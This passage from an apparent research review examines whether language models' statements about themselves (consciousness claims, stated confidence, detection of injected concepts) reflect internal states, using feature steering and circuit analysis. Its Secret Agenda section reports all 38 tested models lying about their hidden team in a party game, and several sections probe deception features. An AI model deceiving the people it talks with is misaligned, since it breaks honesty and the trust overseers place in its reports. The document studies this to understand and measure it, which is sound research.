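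The two signals in OLMo also form at different stages of training. The model's representation of moral content formed during pretraining, and post-training changed its orientation without rebuilding it. The refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the base model, so it came largely from post-training. This would be expected if harmfulness is part of how the model represents the world and refusal is part of how it behaves as an assistant.

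Only the refusal signal, not the confidence signal, is about the model in any sense, and it may just predict and influence the model's next words.

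## Changing features and recording what the model says about itself

When Kazei steered Qwen toward refusal, the result was much the same as when he forced the first word of a refusal. Similarly, when researchers change a feature and then ask a model about itself, the change may affect the words of the answer without affecting any state that the answer describes.

### Deception features and claims of consciousness

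Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, first looked for a prompt that would lead models to claim experiences. Their prompt, which doesn't mention consciousness, describes "a self-referential feedback loop" and tells the model to "focus on any focus itself" while feeding its output back into its input. After the model replied, they asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. Six of seven commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google described an experience in at least 96% of trials, and the seventh did so in 66%. When the researchers instead asked for text about Roman history or for ideas about consciousness, or used no preparatory prompt, the models almost never described one, except that Claude 4 Opus did so in every trial without a preparatory prompt.

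The researchers then used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and a sparse autoencoder that the company Goodfire had trained on it. They chose features whose labels concern deception or roleplay. The six they report individually include "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". After the self-referential prompt, they asked Llama, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?", and told it to answer honestly. Llama answered yes almost every time when they lowered any one of the six features, and much less often when they raised it.

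The main test lowered or raised two to four randomly chosen features together, with 50 trials in each direction. The other prompts had 20 trials in each direction.

| Preparation | Claims of experience, features lowered | Claims of experience, features raised |
|---|---|---|
| Self-referential prompt | 96% | 16% |
| Roman history | 0% | 0% |
| Ideas about consciousness | 0% | 0% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

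AE Studio, where the three researchers worked, points out that if the claims were roleplay, raising roleplay features should produce more of them. Raising them produced fewer, so Berg and colleagues suggest that Llama may be roleplaying when it *denies* being conscious, though they do not claim that it is conscious. They also steered the same features on TruthfulQA, 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Llama's answers were truthful 44% of the time with the features lowered and 20% with them raised. They conclude that the features may track honesty in general.

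The TruthfulQA result is weaker support than it looks because both figures come from steered models. The gap could mean that lowering the features makes Llama more truthful than usual, or only that raising them makes it less truthful.

### Other explanations for the change in answers

With the features raised, Llama called itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness" and described its words as a fabrication. The steering seems to have made pretense a topic of the answer. Anyone who says their awareness is fabricated will also say they are not conscious, so the denial need not come from a dishonest state.

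The features may also affect how readily Llama agrees. A general bias toward "yes" could still leave the zeros in the table, because some prompts may put "yes" too far behind "no" for steering to change the answer. Suppose that lowering the features adds 3 to the logit for "yes" relative to "no". If "yes" starts 1 point behind after the self-referential prompt and 8 points behind after the Roman history prompt, steering puts it 2 points ahead in the first case and leaves it 5 points behind in the second. Asking "Are you without any experience at this moment?" would help test for this bias, because a tendency to agree would then produce denials of consciousness.

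The features might also promote hedging. Llama gave short, unqualified answers such as "Yes. I am here. Now." when the features were lowered, and long explanations about code and algorithms when they were raised. If so, lowering them might let Llama continue in the style of the prompt, which reads like instructions for meditation. This explanation doesn't fit the TruthfulQA result as well, since a cautious answer is less likely to repeat a misconception.

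Finally, the features may control a denial that Llama learned in post-training. Berg and colleagues tested whether lowering them weakens trained restrictions in general by asking for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content. The average scores stayed between 1.00 and 1.35 on a scale from 1 to 5. This is good evidence against a general weakening, but a feature could affect disclaimers about consciousness without affecting refusals of harmful requests. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out such a partial effect and that base models would be a better test.

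Denials of consciousness have some connection to refusals in smaller models. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) had versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 rate from 0 to 10 how much of a mind various things have. Using two directions that did not come from a dictionary, they repeated the questions after ablating the direction for refusing harmful requests, and again after adding a "consciousness vector", a direction along which the models increasingly agree that they are conscious.

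| What the models rated | Unedited | Refusal direction ablated | Consciousness vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 |
| Nature, excluding animals | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 |

Neither ablating the refusal direction nor adding the consciousness vector seems to act on something specific to the model. Ablating the refusal direction more than doubled the models' ratings of their own minds, which a trained denial could plausibly explain, but ratings for technology and nature rose by similar amounts. The models rated themselves about the same as chatbots in every condition. With the consciousness vector added, they almost stopped distinguishing technology from people. A general tendency to give high ratings would have the same effect, and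 the researchers built the vector from agreement.

Even if Berg's features control honesty, an honest answer can be wrong. *The state of AI consciousness research*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that suppressing deception might bring out a habit of claiming consciousness that the model learned from human writing. Berg and colleagues similarly suggest that a model could imitate human descriptions of experience without representing the imitation as roleplay, in which case roleplay features would not be involved.

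### Whether deception features track deception

Berg's interpretation depends on the labels, which Goodfire generates automatically. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) also used Goodfire's features for Llama 3.3 70B, and they warn in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that many of these labels are unreliable.

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested deception-related feature labels on lies told by models. They adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the opposing team. Each model received the transcript of a game in progress in which it was the secret leader and the other players demanded to know which side it was on. Telling the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once.

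In a public dictionary for Google's Gemma models, features labeled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of these lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions responded reliably. The researchers then steered Llama 3.3 70B with features from Goodfire's dictionary, in a version of the game with teams of snails and slugs. Across their experiments they tried more than 100 features related to deception, and none stopped the lying. Llama kept claiming to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs. Lowering a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool worked for at least some concepts.

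One of the features DeLeeuw and colleagues tried has the same label as one of Berg's, "tactical deception and misdirection methods". They set it to −1 and to +1, a wider range than Berg's −0.6 to +0.6, and Llama lied at both settings. If lowering this feature doesn't stop Llama from telling a plain lie, there is less reason to think that lowering it makes Llama honest about consciousness.

The two results don't strictly conflict, because a lie in a game may differ from other deception. Llama's role in the transcript rewards lying, so Llama could have represented its answer as a good move. Berg also combined features, while a single feature may be too weak to overcome the game's incentives. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and they ran as few as two trials for some models.

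Some dictionary features influence lying. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) identified 112 deception features in the small model Qwen3-4B and steered with the ten that recurred most often across its prompts. Lowering them made every deceptive response non-deceptive. Raising them made 21% of the non-deceptive responses deceptive, but it also made half of the deceptive ones non-deceptive. Part of the effect may therefore come from disrupting the model's usual computation, which steering in either direction could do.

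As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of Berg's steering experiment. Besides replicating it, researchers could measure whether the steered features are active when an unsteered Llama denies being conscious. If they are inactive, subtracting them can't remove any deception from the denial.

### What sets a stated confidence

Claims about confidence are easier to study because researchers can compare them with the accuracy of the model's answers. They can also check whether changing the stated number affects what the model does.

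Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, used transcoder features for this purpose. They gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles, such as one about a pencil in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out two boxes, the pencil must be in the third. If it rules out only one, Qwen should express uncertainty. Qwen wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of the uncertain cases when it could express uncertainty with a word such as "might", 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when it could rate its confidence below the maximum of 5.

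The researchers combined two rankings to find the responsible features. One measured how much a feature's activity differed between certain and uncertain stories, and the other used attribution to estimate how much the feature pushed the output toward words such as "might" or "is". Certainty was the default, supported by many features that were active in both kinds of story, and a small group of uncertainty features overrode it. Suppressing the top 20 uncertainty features reduced correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to 0%, while suppressing the top 20 certainty features changed nothing.

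The researchers then strengthened the 20 uncertainty features in cases where Qwen had been wrongly certain.

| How Qwen expressed uncertainty | Strength of the features | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 2.5 times normal | 32 of 34 |
| "I don't know" | 3 times normal | 30 of 82 |
| A rating below 5 | 3 times normal | 1 of 241 |

The researchers chose features that promote "might" and "could", which partly explains the result in the top row. The "I don't know" result is more informative because they didn't choose features for their effect on those words. The ratings barely moved, probably because Qwen gave "5" an average probability of 0.95 in these cases. The same features can therefore change whether Qwen answers without changing its rating much.

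These features seem to represent possibility, a property of the situation, and are probably not about Qwen. Any reader could work out from the story whether the pencil must be in the blue box. Strengthening the features also changed "someone can start a fire" to "someone could start a fire", and neither phrase describes Qwen's knowledge. Qwen uses the same features when it expresses uncertainty about its answer.

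Most experiments on stated confidence use directions averaged over many examples instead of dictionary features. Kumaran and colleagues built a confidence vector of this kind for Gemma 3 27B. Abstention fell from 66.5% under the strongest steering toward low confidence to 7.0% under the strongest steering toward high confidence. Using a statistical analysis, they attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift of probability from the "abstain" option to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in how much confidence Gemma required to answer. However, Gemma abstains when "abstain" is its most probable option, so shifting probability away from that option is almost the same as deciding to answer. The analysis therefore doesn't show that the vector changed an estimate of correctness.

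*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examined where the stated rating comes from. The researchers showed Gemma a question and its own answer, then asked it to rate its confidence. Steering at the line break just after the answer changed the rating, with the largest effect around layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon before the rating also changed it, but only in later layers. Steering one token after the line break had no effect. Gemma processes the line break before the request for a rating, so it seems to prepare the information in advance and retrieve it when asked.

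The researchers also swapped the activations at the line break between questions. When they gave a high-confidence question the activations of a low-confidence one, the rating fell, although the question and answer in Gemma's context stayed the same. To control for general disruption, they also swapped activations between two high-confidence questions. The information at the line break also predicted the rating better than the probabilities of the answer's tokens did. These results are strong evidence that the rating depends on an internal state, though that state might represent how difficult or familiar the question is.

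*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) directly changes the confidence number a model states by steering along the difference between activations from cases with high and low stated confidence. The stated number rises or falls roughly in proportion to the steering strength.

To find out what the number measures, Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models to answer a question and rate their confidence. Later, without having been told to expect it, they chose whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". For each model and set of questions, Kumaran calculated

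gap = AUROC for predicting the later choice − AUROC for predicting correctness

A signal that predicts abstention only because it detects likely errors should have a gap near zero. Among the models that don't write out their reasoning, confidence stated in words had a gap of +0.05 to +0.26. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65. Confidence calculated from token probabilities had a higher AUROC, 0.62 to 0.80, and usually a gap close to zero.

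A gap could also arise if the model abstains whenever its stated confidence is below some threshold. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the later choice but hardly predicted correctness. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained, so the stated number and the decision seem to share an internal basis in that model. Kumaran describes this basis as readiness to commit to an answer, which would make a statement like "90% confident" partly a report of what the model is inclined to do.

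*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) gives a possible reason why this state is a poor guide to accuracy. It traces inflated confidence to a small set of components in the middle and late layers that are insensitive to whether the answer is correct. Changing only the top ten of these components brought stated confidence much closer to accuracy. A different circuit, which runs through earlier layers, retrieves facts.

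Dictionary features may not capture confidence well. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that 307 of 24,576 SAE features in GPT-2 correlated significantly with correctness. Each feature explained less than 6% of the variation, while linear probes explained at least 35%. Some of the features linked to errors were for hedging language, and some of those linked to correct answers were for names and numbers. GPT-2 is a small, old model, but if larger models also spread confidence over many features, changing one feature should have little effect.

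### Restarting after an off-topic answer

Steering can also lead a model to comment on its own output without being asked. McKenzie and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B "explain how" questions while steering it with an unrelated feature. In one example, they asked how to calculate probability and raised a feature for body positions. Llama began writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, even though the steering was still on.

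Such recoveries are rare. Llama started again in 7.4% of steered responses and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. Four smaller Llama and Gemma models did so in less than 1%. None of the 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart. Telling Llama to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the restart rate to 31.7%.

McKenzie and colleagues looked for features involved in restarting by shuffling Llama's answers to 38 questions so that each answer followed the wrong question. They selected 26 features that differed between the matched and shuffled pairs. During steered responses, these features were 4.4 times as active in off-topic passages as in baseline responses, and their activity declined once Llama began to correct itself. Ablating all 26 lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while ablating random features did not lower it. The features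 therefore contribute to restarts, but most restarts happen without them.

The researchers called these features "off-topic detectors" but later dropped the name. About half the features were more active on the *matched* pairs, and some seem to concern the structure of a text or the wording of corrections. Even a real off-topic detector might respond to any mismatch between a question and its answer, whoever wrote the answer.

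Another experiment suggests that Llama detects the problem by reading the text. The researchers gave an unsteered Llama an off-topic opening to continue. It corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. The steered model corrected itself in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of its corrections succeeded. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction, and steering makes corrections less likely. A correction that depends on text the model has already written doesn't meet Lindsey's internality criterion.

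It is harder to explain how Llama stays on topic after a restart. On-topic text makes further on-topic text more likely, so the researchers gave the steered model an on-topic opening of equal length. Compared with the result with no opening, Llama's own text after a restart improved 2.1 times as much as the text that followed the supplied opening. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the recovery. The rest could reflect some internal resistance to the steering, but the experiment doesn't identify a feature that represents the steering or its effects.

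### Representations that a model can put into words

Researchers who pick a feature first and then test its effect on a model's reports can miss the features that matter most for those reports. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) instead start with the words a model could say and find the internal directions that make the model more likely to say them, now or later in the text.

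Their method, the Jacobian lens, begins with a small change to the activation vector h at layer ℓ and position t. The change affects the final layer at that position and every later one. A Jacobian is a matrix that records the rate of each of these effects. The researchers average it over positions and 1,000 texts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

Multiplying J(ℓ) by the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. An activation that points strongly along the "soccer" direction tends to make the model say "soccer" at some point. The averaging matters because a direction might promote "soccer" in one sentence but not in others.

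In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "soccer" scored highly on the lens. They swapped the activation's coordinates along the "soccer" and "rugby" directions and left everything else unchanged. For example, coordinates of 5 for soccer and 1 for rugby would become 1 and 5. Claude then answered "Rugby". Across many categories, swaps like this moved the new word into the model's five most likely outputs in 88% of trials.

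This shows that the directions control the answer, but Claude may have chosen a sport only when it had to name one, rather than reporting an earlier thought. The researchers also injected these directions while Claude read a question about implanted thoughts, and Claude usually named the concept when later asked what it had detected.

To learn whether other representations of the same concept could have this effect, they averaged Claude's activations after requests such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted a baseline. They then split the resulting vector into a combination of 16 lens directions, which accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, and the remainder. With both parts scaled to the same size, swaps succeeded in 59% of trials using the lens part and 5% of trials using the remainder. When they also prevented later layers from restoring the concept along the lens directions,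 the remainder had no effect on the answers.

The method accounts for some of this difference, because the lens selects directions by their effect on words and leaves the less effective ones in the remainder. But the remainder contains more than 90% of the variance, so the result still shows that a model can represent much about a concept in a form that contributes little to its reports.

Gurnee and colleagues obtained the lens directions without an autoencoder, and each one corresponds to a token, so they are not features from a trained dictionary. They suggest that, if the superposition hypothesis is right, the lens directions are a small subset of all the features. They can also score an SAE feature by how much of its direction a few lens directions reproduce. The lens misses many concepts that take more than one token to name, so a low score doesn't prove that a model can't report what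 a feature represents.

A self-directed feature could influence a model's behavior without being available for the model to report. The paper gives an example with grammar. When Claude read a passage set in the past and predicted the next word, it used the right tense, but "past" appeared on the lens only when Claude's task was to name the tense. In predicting the word, Claude had used the tense without representing it in a form it could easily name. Something similar may happen when Claude adds two numbers correctly but misdescribes how it did so.

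The lens also shows words that seem to concern the Assistant. When the researchers asked Claude to count to five and "introspect deeply", words such as "thoughts", "claude" and "consciousness" scored highly while it counted, but these could just reflect the subject of the request. A comparison between a base model and its post-trained version is more suggestive. After post-training, the lens showed "fictional" when the model played a character other than Claude, and "damn" when it failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have. Gurnee and colleagues read such words as traces of the Assistant monitoring its own behavior, though "damn" might also be the expected reaction of any character who fails at a task.

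The researchers compare the lens directions to the "global workspace", a proposed system in the brain that makes a small amount of information available for speech, reasoning and action. The main difference is that the brain's workspace is recurrent. It broadcasts information back to the processes that supplied it, and these loops keep the information active. In a language model, information passes through the layers only once for each token. The researchers also found no clear counterpart to the brain's separate processors, and they don't know whether concepts compete for a place in the model's workspace as sharply as the theory says they do in the brain. They therefore claim a similarity in function, not in architecture, and take no position on whether the model has experiences.

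## How models detect concepts injected into their activations

In concept injection experiments, researchers add a vector representing a concept to a model's activations, and the model must first say whether a vector was added. This is harder than naming a sport after researchers strengthen the model's representation of soccer, because the model can answer "soccer" without detecting anything about its own state. Concept injection experiments are the most direct causal evidence that a model's statements about itself can depend on its internal state. In one open model, researchers have traced many of the features involved.

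### Making and adding a concept vector

Lindsey published the first of these experiments, on Anthropic's Claude models, in October 2025. To make a vector for bread, he gave Claude the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations h at one layer, on the last token before the reply. He then subtracted the average for the same prompt with other words:

v = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

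He injected the concept by steering with this vector at the same layer, with strength α. He started just before the question and continued throughout Claude's reply.

The prompt told Claude that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on some trials. It then asked whether Claude noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. In one failed trial, Claude denied detecting anything and then mentioned its "typical amphitheaters". It remarked that this was odd only afterward, when it could have noticed the oddity by reading its own words.

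Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injected concepts about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, the commercial Claude models never claimed to detect one.

When injections were weak, Claude usually just denied detecting a thought. Sometimes the concept still influenced the denial, as when Claude added that the ocean "remains calm". At high strengths, Claude talked about the concept instead of reporting a thought about it, for example by describing a speck of dust. The explanation in the prompt also seems to affect detection. When Lindsey asked only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of affirmative replies from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept.

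In another experiment, Lindsey didn't mention injected thoughts to Claude. He inserted the word "bread" as Claude's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, Claude called the word an accident. If he also injected the bread vector into the activations from before that reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Claude therefore seems to use its earlier activations to judge whether it meant to say something. The vector might also have made bread seem relevant to the conversation, as a mention of bread in the text would. In a separate test, however, Claude could copy a sentence word for word and also name a concept injected over it, so injections don't simply replace what it reads.

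### Whether injection just makes a model say "yes"

An injected vector could produce correct reports by making the model more agreeable. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Claude unrelated questions whose answer was no, and Claude did not say "yes" more often. Claude might also say "yes" to get a chance to talk about the concept. When Lindsey invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials.

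The results for other models are less clear. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Injections rarely made either model say "yes" to plain questions such as whether penguins live at the North Pole. But Qwen agreed more often with false claims that had the same experimental framing as the original question. At one layer and strength, 29% of the time it said that it could feel its hands, and 16.3% of the time it said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind.

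At many layers, Qwen reported an injection into *another* model about as often as it reported one into itself, so Lederman and Mahowald discount those layers. At the layers they rely on, Qwen reported its own injections more often than it agreed with any of the false claims. They once took the gap between Qwen's reports about itself and about the other model as evidence of direct access to its own state. They lost confidence in this when a longer prompt about Qwen itself reduced the reports at early layers about as much as asking about the other model did.

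In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for a bias toward "yes" in the vectors themselves. They injected 500 concepts into layer 37 of Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. Gemma reported an injection in 38% of trials on average and gave no false alarms. The rate ranged from 100% for garlic to 0% for 63 concepts, including silk.

Detection depends heavily on a single direction, but that direction does not account for the whole effect. Opposite vectors, such as garlic minus trees and trees minus garlic, both triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, which could not happen if detection depended only on a push along one "yes" direction. The researchers also split each vector into two parts, one along the direction that best separated easily detected concepts from the rest, and the other containing everything else. Replacing the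 first part of easily detected vectors with values from poorly detected ones lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%, and replacing the second part lowered it to 44.4%.

### Evidence carriers and gates

Macar and colleagues then looked for the parts of Gemma that lead it to report an injection. At each later layer, they replaced the MLP's output with its average when there was no injection. Doing this at layer 45 had the largest effect, lowering the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%.

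To find individual features, they used transcoders that Google had trained on Gemma. They scored each feature on the last token before the reply:

score = a × d · (u(Yes) − u(No))

Here a is the feature's strength, d is the direction it adds, and u(Yes) and u(No) are the output weights for the two words. A negative score means the feature pushes the model toward "No". The researchers called the 200 features with the most negative scores "gates".

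Other features, called "evidence carriers", become stronger as the injection does and suppress the gates. The carriers are most common in layer 38, just after the injection, while the gates are in layers 45 to 61. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and each contributes very little.

The table shows two tests of each group. In one, the researchers kept the injection but ablated the features, which in this study means resetting them to their values without the injection. In the other, they left out the injection but set the features to the values they have with it.

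| Features changed | Detection with injection, before any change | After resetting the features | Detection without injection, features set as if there were one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 gates | 39.5% | 10.1% | up to 25.1% |
| About 441,000 carriers | 38.6% | 13.8% | about 10.5% |
| 200 features that most favor "Yes" | about 39% | little change | near 0% |

The gates are therefore necessary for most detections and can produce some by themselves. Part of this is expected, because the researchers chose the gates for favoring "No", and restoring such features should produce more denials. But the features they chose for favoring "Yes" had almost no effect. Injection seems to work mainly by removing a default "No" rather than by adding a "Yes".

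This arrangement resembles the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar names suppress a default refusal.

The highest-ranked gate is feature 9959 in layer 45. It is most active without an injection and becomes weaker as the experimenter either adds more of a concept or subtracts more of it. A graph of its strength looks like an upside-down V. One feature reading the injected vector directly could not produce this shape, because its input is a weighted sum that can only rise or only fall as α increases. Two carriers can produce it together. In a made-up example, one carrier responds to adding the concept and the other to subtracting it:

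c₁ = max(0, α), c₂ = max(0, −α), gate = max(0, 10 − 2c₁ − 2c₂)

| Injection strength α | c₁ | c₂ | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

This may be why, in Lindsey's experiments, subtracting a concept from Claude's activations could trigger detection about as well as adding it.

To check that carriers suppress the gate in Gemma, Macar and colleagues reset all of its carriers during an injection. The gate's strength roughly doubled, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 across six concepts. The same happened for "monuments", which Gemma never detected. For such concepts the carriers seem to suppress the gate too little. However, this gate's strength alone explains little of the variation in detection (r = −0.23).

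### Features for "no", granite and surprise

Taken individually, few of these features appear to be about the model itself. Feature 9959 responds to text just before an emphatic "no", including "can't say no", "oh no" and answers to customers' questions. Another important gate responds to idioms such as "look no further" and "to no avail". The strongest carriers include features for geological terms when the injected concept is granite and for astronomy when it is constellations. Others respond to interjections and informal changes of subject.

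A researcher who labeled these features from the texts that activate them would have no reason to connect them with introspection. Gemma's answer depends on its own state because of how the features are connected, so a search for features labeled "my activations have changed" would have missed the mechanism. Such a feature might still exist, since the transcoders cover only the MLPs and leave some of the MLPs' output unexplained.

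If feature 9959 favors "No" in general, as its label suggests, suppressing it should make Gemma more likely to say "yes" to any question. But in Claude, injections didn't affect answers to unrelated questions. Researchers could test this in Gemma by measuring the gates while asking an unrelated question about penguins during an injection. If the gates stayed active, the carriers' influence would have to depend on the question. If the gates weakened but Gemma still said no, other features must be supporting that answer.

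### Where the ability comes from

Gemma's base model claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and in about the same share with one. Feature 9959 also showed a much weaker upside-down V in the base model, but the transcoders came from the chat model and may fit the base model poorly. Replacing whole MLP outputs doesn't involve a transcoder, and it didn't reveal an important layer in the base model either, so this result is better evidence that the circuit develops during post-training.

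Macar and colleagues tested published versions of OLMo 3.1 32B to find out which stage of post-training matters. OLMo still gave many false alarms after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The false alarms nearly disappeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two answers.

The researchers then trained the fine-tuned version themselves on 5,000 such pairs and measured

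margin = detection rate − false-alarm rate

| Training | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None beyond supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| More fine-tuning, on the better answers only | −13.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with "better" and "worse" assigned at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with "better" and "worse" reversed | −21.8 |

Training on good answers alone is therefore not enough, and the comparison with worse answers is important. The subject of the answers mattered less, as pairs about mathematics alone gave a margin of +7.8. The researchers don't know why this training has the effect. DPO may mainly teach the model when to say "no", leaving existing signals of a disturbance to override that answer. Their own DPO training of Gemma's base model produced a margin of at most +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's chat model, so Google's post-training must contribute something else.

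Weakening the models' learned tendency to refuse also raised detection.

Macar and colleagues got a larger improvement by training one vector and adding it to the output of an MLP in Gemma on every trial. They trained it on 400 concepts, with target sentences that correctly reported the injected word or its absence, and tested it on 100 others. With the vector at layer 29, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points, and the rate of detecting and correctly naming the concept rose by 54.7 points, with no false alarms. Because the vector is the same on every trial, it can't indicate whether a concept was injected, so that information must already have been present in Gemma. The researchers think the vector mostly makes Gemma report it more assertively.

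### Gate heads and router heads

Macar and colleagues found no attention head that was critical for detection, and removing whole attention layers one at a time had little effect. Zou and colleagues asked models which of ten tokens carried an injected vector, and found attention heads that control the report. Zou's team did not use transcoders and read each answer directly from the model's scores for the allowed labels, whereas Macar's team used another language model to judge the replies.

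Zou and colleagues trained a search procedure to select 32 attention heads in each of Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B that together control whether the model names a position or answers "none". These "gate heads" make up 3% to 4% of each model's heads and are different components from Macar's gate features. In a later layer, one or two "router heads" help select which position the model names. They attend to the token just after the injected one, and redirecting their attention to another position often changed the model's answer to that position.

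To separate the two roles, the researchers started from a prompt without an injection. They set the gate heads' outputs to what they would be if the vector were injected at one position, and the router heads' outputs to what they would be if it were injected at another.

| Model | Named the gate heads' position | Named the router heads' position |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 37.8% |
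| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 40.1% |

The answer mostly followed the router heads, although the models often gave neither position.

The difference in tasks can explain much of the disagreement about attention. Macar's team built on Lindsey's procedure, in which the vector is present at the last token of the prompt. The model chooses its answer at that token, so an MLP can read the vector there. Zou's team injected a vector at one earlier token, so attention had to carry the information to the last token. They chose to study attention heads for this reason and left the role of MLPs as an open question.

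Macar's team also used a different method, testing individual heads or single layers, which could miss a group of heads like Zou's. Zou's gate heads are spread over four to eight layers, and the selected heads stood out clearly from random ones only in groups of more than 16. Macar's team says that attention layers contribute collectively and that their role remains unclear. Injecting a vector at one early token in Gemma 3 27B could test whether the model's attention heads control feature 9959.

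Zou's results also vary with the answer format. Without an injection, Llama still output a position on 30% of prompts when the labels were digits in order, and on 87% when the digits were shuffled. Its reports are therefore much less reliable than those of Claude or the larger Gemma.

### When only the prompt makes the state unusual

Lindsey's trials either injected a concept or did nothing unusual. A model could therefore succeed by detecting that its state was odd, without distinguishing an injection from any other cause. To test this, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition that changed only the text. A passage before the question told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, that everything was about that concept, and that it had to bring the concept up in every response.

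In one version of the test, the model could say only whether or not the researcher had injected a thought. The table shows how often three models said that the researcher had.

| Model | Nothing changed | Vector injected | Gaslight prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often after the prompt as after a real injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's result better, but they also often wrongly reported an injection after the prompt.

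In another version, the models could also answer that the researcher had manipulated the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B gave these answers under one wording:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a vector | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the gaslight prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

When there was an injection, Llama named the prompt as the source almost as often as it answered correctly. It claimed an injection more than twice as often after a real one as after the gaslight prompt, so its answers may carry some information about the source. But the rates differed widely between concepts, and with another wording Llama performed near chance and favored the injection answer. Because of these results, Singh and colleagues suspect that models detect only a general irregularity.

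The comparison probably understates Gemma's ability to detect injections. Singh's team got its best two-option result at layer 8, while Macar's team injected at layer 37 and got a detection rate more than three times as high. Singh's prompt also required the reply to begin with a number, and Macar's team found that a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma. These differences don't explain why the gaslight prompt produced so many false reports.

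Other controls show that odd text doesn't always lead a model to report an injection. Zou and colleagues replaced one of the ten tokens with a concept word, without an injection, and the models named its position in only 1% to 11% of trials. Lederman and Mahowald changed the model's earlier reply from "Ok." to an out-of-place word such as "Bread.", and neither Qwen nor Llama then claimed an injection. But a single strange word is a much weaker disturbance than a page of instructions to obsess over it, so these results limit the objection but don't refute it.

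The objection also has limited bearing on introspection. Singh and colleagues point out that a system could monitor its own states without knowing their source, much as a person can notice a strange thought without knowing its cause. Conversely, a model could tell the two conditions apart by recognizing a typical sign of each, without any second-order representation.

A more specific test would use Macar's circuit to check whether the gaslight prompt suppresses feature 9959 through the same carriers. If it does, the circuit responds to unusual states in general. If the prompt produces a "yes" in some other way, Gemma's similar answers in the two conditions would come from different mechanisms.

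### Noticing a thought without naming it

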